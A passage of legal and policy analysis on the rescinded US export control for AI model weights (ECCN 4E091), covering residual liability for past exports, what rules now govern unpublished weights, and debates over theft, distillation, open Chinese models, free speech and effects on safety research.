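A US developer that sent covered weights to a company in Brazil in March 2026 without a licence would have broken the rule as written. License Exception AIA would not have applied because the recipient was Brazilian. ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations, the compliance date had passed, and a violation of section 764.2(a) requires no intent.

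Removing the entry in November 2026 probably did not erase that violation. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute people for breaking a wartime price regulation that had since been revoked, because the statute behind it was still in force. The Export Control Reform Act is also still in force. BIS could have included an amnesty for earlier exports of weights in the new rule, but the rule's summary contains none. The phrase "has never been enforced" describes BIS's past conduct and is not a commitment about the future.

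BIS did address past conduct involving chips. Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed destinations have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier such arrangements were legal. A company that trained a model for a Chinese customer during the gap may therefore face more legal risk under the chip rules than under ECCN 4E091.

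#### What the promise covered

Commerce's announcement applied only to the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter whose transfer also violated another part of the EAR could not rely on it for that violation. The table covers transfers of a covered model's weights.

| Transfer | Violation on paper? | Did the announcement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, to a British company's ordinary server in London | Apparently not, because the storage conditions of License Exception AIA did not apply yet | Not needed |
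| March 2026, to the same server | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026, to a company in Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026, to a Chinese university on the Entity List | Yes, under two sets of rules | Only for the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2026, to a company in Brazil | No | Not needed |

For the transfers it did cover, the announcement was a statement of policy, which Commerce could change. Commerce did not rule out later penalties for exports made while the policy lasted. The policy also covered only Commerce's own enforcement officials, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges.

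#### How long the risk lasts

Congress did not set a separate time limit for penalties when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The general federal limit of five years for civil penalties and most crimes therefore applies.

| Date of export | Government's time limit |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | 15 May 2030 |
| 15 January 2026 | 15 January 2031 |
| 18 November 2026 | 18 November 2031 |

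The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, almost 16 months before the five-year limit runs out on even the earliest exports in the gap. A new administration with different views on weights could in theory bring cases over those exports. In April 2024 Congress doubled the limit for violations of the main sanctions laws to ten years, and it could do the same for export violations whose five years have not run out.

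#### What an exporter could argue

The best defence is that the government publicly said the rule was no longer operating. Under a doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, US courts sometimes refuse to convict a person who reasonably relied on an official's statement that the conduct was legal. Courts also require agencies to give fair notice of what they prohibit before imposing civil penalties.

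Commerce's wording helps the exporter. It headed the release "Announces Rescission" and, as GAO notes, described the rule's requirements in the past tense. But a decision not to enforce a rule does not make violating it legal. A prosecutor would point to the PDF, in which the rescission was only "initiated", and to the rule's text, which was still in the regulations. An exporter who had read only the web page would have a better case than a company whose lawyers had studied both versions.

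This defence also depends on the date. In May 2025, an exporter could reasonably expect the formal repeal within weeks. By the summer of 2026, GAO had published a decision explaining that the rule was still in effect, and an exporter who relied on the announcement was relying mainly on Commerce not to enforce the rule.

Criminal charges would be harder to bring than civil ones, because the government would have to prove that the exporter acted wilfully. An engineer who sincerely believed that the rule had been repealed did not know that the export was unlawful. The announcement would be a weaker defence for someone who did know, such as an engineer who wrote to a colleague "it's still illegal, but they aren't enforcing it".

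A case of either kind seems very unlikely. It would punish people for something the government had publicly said it would not punish, under a control it then removed. A judge would probably have little sympathy for such a case. The risk is greatest for someone whose transfer would have been alarming under any policy, such as an employee who secretly sent a frontier model to a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors could also use other laws against that person, including those on trade secrets and espionage.

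An exporter can reduce the remaining risk with little effort by keeping both versions of the press release and recording the transfer, its date and why it thought the transfer was allowed. The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years anyway.

#### Weights that are still abroad

The recipient has a separate problem under section 764.2(e), which bans dealing with items known to have been exported illegally. If the March 2026 export to Brazil was a violation and the Brazilian company knows this, the company could read the section to mean that running the model in 2027 is a new violation, even though anyone could by then send it a new copy without a licence.

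Section 764.2(e) allows this result because it depends on whether the earlier export was illegal, even if the same export would be legal today. The five-year limit would also run from each new act rather than the original export. This result would be absurd, and BIS would have no good reason to insist on it, but a cautious company could ask BIS for permission under section 764.5, or delete its copy and have the developer send another.

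### What governs unpublished weights now

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but most are now probably EAR99, the category for unlisted items. A developer can generally send EAR99 weights to Switzerland, India or Brazil without a licence, regardless of how the recipient stores them or how many operations it took to train the model.

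This changes the answers to several of the worked cases. After 19 November 2026, without an export licence, the visiting researcher can ordinarily receive the weights in San Francisco, the engineer can take them to Toronto on an unencrypted laptop, and an employee can send them to the UK AI Security Institute, a university in Zurich or a journalist in Hamburg. The company's permission matters as much as before.

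Sending model weights to China no longer requires a licence merely because of what they are. It may still require one because of who will receive them or how they will be used, under the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 of the EAR. A model designed specifically for a weapon could instead fall under the State Department's arms regulations. But the EAR would ordinarily allow an American developer to send a frontier model's weights to a private Chinese company that is not on a restricted list and has no known military or weapons purpose.

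Weights trained abroad face even fewer restrictions. With section 734.9(l) removed, US export law does not cover the Munich company's model merely because the company trained it on US-controlled chips. The law can still apply for other reasons, for instance if the company sends the model to the United States or built it from an American model's unpublished weights.

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let an American developer serving customers in Brazil put a covered model in its own São Paulo data centre only if the building met strict security conditions. The developer can now copy the model there without meeting any export conditions for the weights, but chips going to Brazil are subject to a new licence requirement. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting cycle began on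 1 December 2026.

BIS could bring back a control on weights as quickly as it removed this one, because the Export Control Reform Act allows it to act without notice. Under part 744, it can also require an individual company, by letter, to get a licence for particular exports that it links to weapons or military-intelligence uses. These letters are not always public, so a developer may face a restriction that does not appear in the Code of Federal Regulations.

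Congress could impose stricter controls than BIS did. In January 2025, two weeks after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would prohibit all exports of AI technology to China, which could cover weights regardless of how much computation was used to train them. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although a senator can reintroduce the same text. Anyone planning to send weights abroad therefore needs to check the regulations in force on the day of the transfer and keep a dated copy.

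## Whether the control would have worked

BIS intended ECCN 4E091 to keep the most capable weights away from arms-embargoed countries and to secure the copies that developers stored abroad. Nobody can measure how well the control would have achieved these aims, because the Commerce Department never enforced it. The indirect evidence comes from how developers treated their weights without enforcement, from the open models that Chinese companies released in 2026, and from June 2026, when Commerce restricted access to two American models by letter.

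### The case for controlling weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that exporting an advanced model raised the risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. This explains why the licence requirement covered the whole world, since a stolen copy is equally useful whichever country it was taken from.

Weights also offer a way around a shortage of chips. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its July 2024 report on open weights, warns that available weights could help countries of concern build stronger AI industries and undercut US chip controls. NTIA was discussing published weights, but the point applies at least as strongly to secret ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips for months, while running one copy takes only enough chips to hold the file in memory. For a trillion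 parameters at two bytes each, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory:

(10^12 × 2 bytes) ÷ (8 × 10^10 bytes per chip) = 25 chips

The actual number of chips would be somewhat higher, because the program also needs working memory. At four bits per parameter, seven chips would hold the file. A government unable to train such a model could therefore still run a few copies for its intelligence service, though it could not serve millions of users.

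The rule drew 67 public comments, according to the Federal Register. Much of the outside support concerned chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supports the rule and calls it essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling. Lennart Heim's January 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, archived in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, explains the rule as a way to use computing power as leverage.

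The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy came closer to an argument about weights when it predicted, in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, that countries with the most advanced models and the capacity to deploy them broadly would have a strategic edge. Stealing a model's weights would not give a rival that capacity.

### The case against

Some critics wanted American models to spread as widely as possible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that developers need their models to be used around the world to collect worldwide usage data for research. This objection to ECCN 4E091 is weak because the control did not restrict apps or APIs. A developer gets usage data from requests to its own servers and may learn nothing from a copy running on a customer's machines.

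Advocates of open models fear restrictions on publishing weights. A Brookings article calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. The rule exempted published weights, so it did not restrict these developers directly, but they could still worry that the government would later extend licensing from closed weights to open ones.

The Trump administration, which withdrew the rule, objected mainly to its burden on companies and its effect on foreign relations. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), also rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing new models.

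Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could have access to two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government feared a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce later removed the controls, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes.

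The letter went much further than ECCN 4E091, which would not have affected ordinary users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on Commerce's authority to treat a user's access as an export. It also calls it unlikely that Commerce could have relied on an entry in the control list, because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. ECCN 4E091 was in fact still in the regulations in June 2026, but it would not have helped Commerce because it covered the weights and not the use of the model.

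### Whether developers needed to be told

American frontier developers already kept their model weights secret before BIS required a licence to export them. They have traditionally run their models on their own servers and sold access through APIs, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has little reason to give the weights to a foreign firm, so the licence requirement may mostly have banned transfers that developers didn't want to make anyway.

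A developer has less interest in keeping its model weights secret than the public does. It loses sales if a competitor gets a copy, but it does not bear the harm from an attack that someone else carries out with the weights. Suppose a foreign government offers $1 billion for a copy. If the developer expects to lose $300 million in sales, the deal is profitable, even if the expected harm to other people is $5 billion. A developer close to bankruptcy would be under even more pressure to sell, since the weights might be its most valuable remaining asset.

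It is not publicly known whether any American developer considered such a sale in 2025 or 2026. If none did, the licence requirement would have prevented little and placed little burden on developers. The rule would have mattered more in the ordinary case of a developer copying its model to a data centre abroad to give customers there faster service. The storage conditions would have made that developer spend more on security than it might have chosen to.

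### Theft

Breaking into a company's computers was already a crime, and making the theft an export violation as well would not have deterred a foreign intelligence service. Only the rule's conditions on how weights were stored could have made theft harder.

In May 2024, RAND published a detailed study of how to secure AI model weights. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states and sets out five levels of security.

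BIS based its conditions mainly on FedRAMP High, then added measures specific to weights. It described the theft of weights as an extreme risk, but it started from a standard that the government considers sufficient only for its unclassified data. The added measures partly made up for this. The limit on how fast data could leave would have been especially useful because it could slow an attacker who had already broken in, but whether it would have stopped a determined state is uncertain.

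The storage conditions also applied only to exports. ECCN 4E091 did not require a developer to protect the copies it kept in California. Suppose p is the chance that someone steals the weights from the developer's home site while the model is still worth stealing, and q is the chance at each of n foreign sites. If the risks are independent:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

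If p is 10%, q is 5% and there are five foreign sites, the chance of theft is about 30%. If the storage conditions reduced q to 1%, it would fall to about 14%. Better security abroad could not bring it below 10%, the risk at home. These numbers are invented. The risks would also not be independent, because a thief who found the Dublin data centre too well guarded could try San Francisco instead. The rule was therefore better suited to securing weights abroad than to keeping them from countries of concern, which could steal them in the United States.

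### Training computation as a measure of danger

The best evidence against the threshold is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered them unless the rule on synthetic data raised their totals to that level.

The problem gets worse as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If a model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2025, an equally capable model would take 5 × 10^25 a year later and would be exempt, though its abilities would be just as dangerous. BIS would have had to amend the entry to keep up, because Note 2 could raise the effective threshold above 10^26 but never lower it.

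Supporters of the threshold can answer that BIS only wanted to delay each new generation of models. Once many companies can cheaply train a model with a given ability, no licence requirement can contain that ability, and frontier developers will usually use efficiency gains to train stronger models. This is a good argument for leaving old capabilities uncontrolled, but it does not explain why a record-setting model should be exempt because its developer trained it efficiently.

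Testing models for dangerous abilities would match the purpose of the control better than a computation threshold, but the results depend on the tester's skill, and a developer cannot know them before training. BIS could have tested only the models above a computation threshold and controlled those that showed dangerous abilities. That would have needed expert staff and time. A threshold alone is easier to apply, because a developer can estimate training computation in an afternoon, but that doesn't make it accurate.

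### Distillation and open Chinese models

A foreign government or company can get the abilities of an advanced American model in several ways, and ECCN 4E091 addressed only some of them.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Would ECCN 4E091 have restricted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a copy of closed weights | The whole model | Yes |
| Stealing a copy | The whole model | On paper; the storage conditions protected only copies abroad |
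| Distilling the model through its API | An imitation, usually weaker | No |
| Downloading an open Chinese model | A different model, usually somewhat weaker | No |

#### Distillation

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which anyone with API access can collect. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities by querying them systematically. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025.

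It is unclear how much distillation has helped such laboratories. American developers have a commercial interest in blaming it for their rivals' progress, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of a model's abilities came from training on another model's answers.

An article in Just Security argues that a model's outputs are a national security problem whether or not the government controls its weights. A frontier model can probably generate export-controlled technical information.

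The weights still have value even when rivals can distill a model. A developer can limit how many questions a customer asks and close suspicious accounts, but a rival with a copy of the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without safeguards, and nobody could cut it off. If Chinese companies go to such trouble to collect a model's answers, the model itself must be worth a good deal to them.

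#### Open models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with leading models. A government that can download such a model has less reason to steal an American one.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI by denying it to others, and that trying to do so sends customers to China. They give three main pieces of evidence:

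- The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, and advertised access without borders.
- Chinese open models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.
- Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's open model Qwen.

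The timing of GLM-5.2 proves little, because Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight. The letter can have affected only the release date and the advertising. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity on one service, where low prices matter a lot, and they exclude customers who buy directly from American developers. The national models are better evidence, because a government that builds on Qwen has made a long-term choice. But foreign customers were frightened in June by the sudden loss of access, and ECCN 4E091 would not have taken access away from anyone.

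In December 2026, the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. A control on closed weights could delay a country that can download the open models by roughly that long at most. BIS wanted a delay, so those months have some value, particularly if the newest models can find software flaws that older ones miss. The benefit depends on whether defenders use the time to fix those flaws. If open models caught up completely, Note 2 would also remove many closed models from the control.

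A second article in Just Security similarly concludes that export controls in general may buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI when developers everywhere share and adapt open models.

The supply of Chinese open models may not last. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their release to Huawei's strategy in telecoms: companies give the weights away, sell the products around them and profit from customers' dependence. A company that gives weights away for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If China imposed such restrictions, closed American weights would become more valuable to everyone else, and the case for protecting them would be stronger.

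Nobody can recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. ECCN 4E091 covered one chokepoint, the transfer of weights that are still secret, but Bureau officials left another, the decision to publish, to developers.

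### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. If sharing weights is speech, a licence requirement may be such a law. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after companies had begun to rely on it.

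The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech.

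In 1999, a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein. It objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and did not allow proper court review. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. The panel's reasoning is influential but does not bind any court.

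Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence, but not the same programs in electronic form. A district court ruled against him. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the restriction serves an important interest and does not burden speech much more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

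Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers can read each other's code but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing and that a limit on sending them targets the dangerous things they enable. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld limits of this kind, even for source code. Another Lawfare article explains that developers train language models on speech and that the weights reflect statistical patterns. A process that starts with speech does not always produce speech, which weakens any argument from this description that the weights are speech. For example, few people would call a count of how often each letter appears in Shakespeare a message, even though it also reflects his writing.

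The government would also have had an easier case than in the 1990s, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to make their work public, whereas ECCN 4E091 left developers free to publish. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion for published material as a way of writing First Amendment values into the export rules. The best challenger would probably have been an academic who wanted to send unpublished weights to a colleague in Zurich for a joint project.

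That academic could have challenged the licensing procedure. BIS set a presumption of denial for the Zurich application and did not explain what evidence would overcome it. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the main statute for challenging federal agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. The Ninth Circuit panel criticised similar features of the encryption rules. BIS could have reduced the risk of such a challenge with little effort by publishing its criteria and setting a short deadline for deciding researchers' applications.

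A control on publishing weights would face much more serious constitutional objections. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Exempting published weights therefore made ECCN 4E091 easier to defend in court, but it also left the largest gap in the control's protection against dangerous models.

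### The cost to safety work

Some safety research requires the weights or something close to them. Researchers can test a model's behaviour through an API, but to find out how the model produces that behaviour, they have to look at its internal calculations. They may also want to train the model further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

The rule would have made cooperation on AI safety testing harder outside the listed destinations. In November 2024, ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to cooperate on testing. Two of them, Singapore and Kenya, were not on BIS's list, so their institutes could not have received covered weights under License Exception AIA and would have faced a presumption of denial. The British, Canadian and Japanese institutes could have received weights only if their storage met the security conditions.

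A developer could have avoided part of this burden by running a foreign researcher's experiments on its own servers and sending back the results. The results could include activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing a request. ECCN 4E091 did not cover activations because they are not learned during training.

This method has a limit, because someone with enough activations can work out the weights. For a simple layer without biases, if X holds the inputs for many examples and Y the corresponding outputs, then:

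Y = X × W

A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. A researcher with the exact inputs and outputs for 10,000 sufficiently different examples could solve for all the weights. A developer that sent complete records of every layer's inputs and outputs would in effect have been sending the model, and BIS could have treated that as evasion. The developer could have sent activations from a few layers, or for a small number of examples, with much less risk.

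Restrictions on a developer's own foreign staff could have done more damage than restrictions on outsiders. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might keep researchers from fixing the problems that worried the government. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who count as foreign persons must be lower. The AI Diffusion Rule largely avoided this problem by exempting permanent regular employees, but students, visiting researchers and short-term contractors, who do a fair amount of safety research, would still have needed authorisation. Commerce's June letter, by contrast, expressly included Anthropic's foreign staff.

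The rule might also have made employees more cautious than it required. The entry covered only parameters, not written accounts of safety problems, but an engineer would have had to know that. Because even an innocent mistake could bring a civil penalty, a company's lawyers might have told staff to ask before sending anything technical abroad. Some warnings would then have arrived late or never. A manager who wanted to keep a problem quiet could also have cited export law, and few engineers would have known enough to disagree.

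There is no direct evidence of such caution, because the rule was never enforced. Anthropic's response to the June letter shows only that a company may restrict far more people than the government asked when it cannot tell whom a control covers. BIS could have prevented some of the confusion by publishing an answer that said test results, incident reports and descriptions of a model's behaviour did not fall under ECCN 4E091.

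Foreign evaluators may face restrictions even though the entry is gone. The Trump administration has a newer framework for advanced models but had not published it by October 2026. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether that framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.
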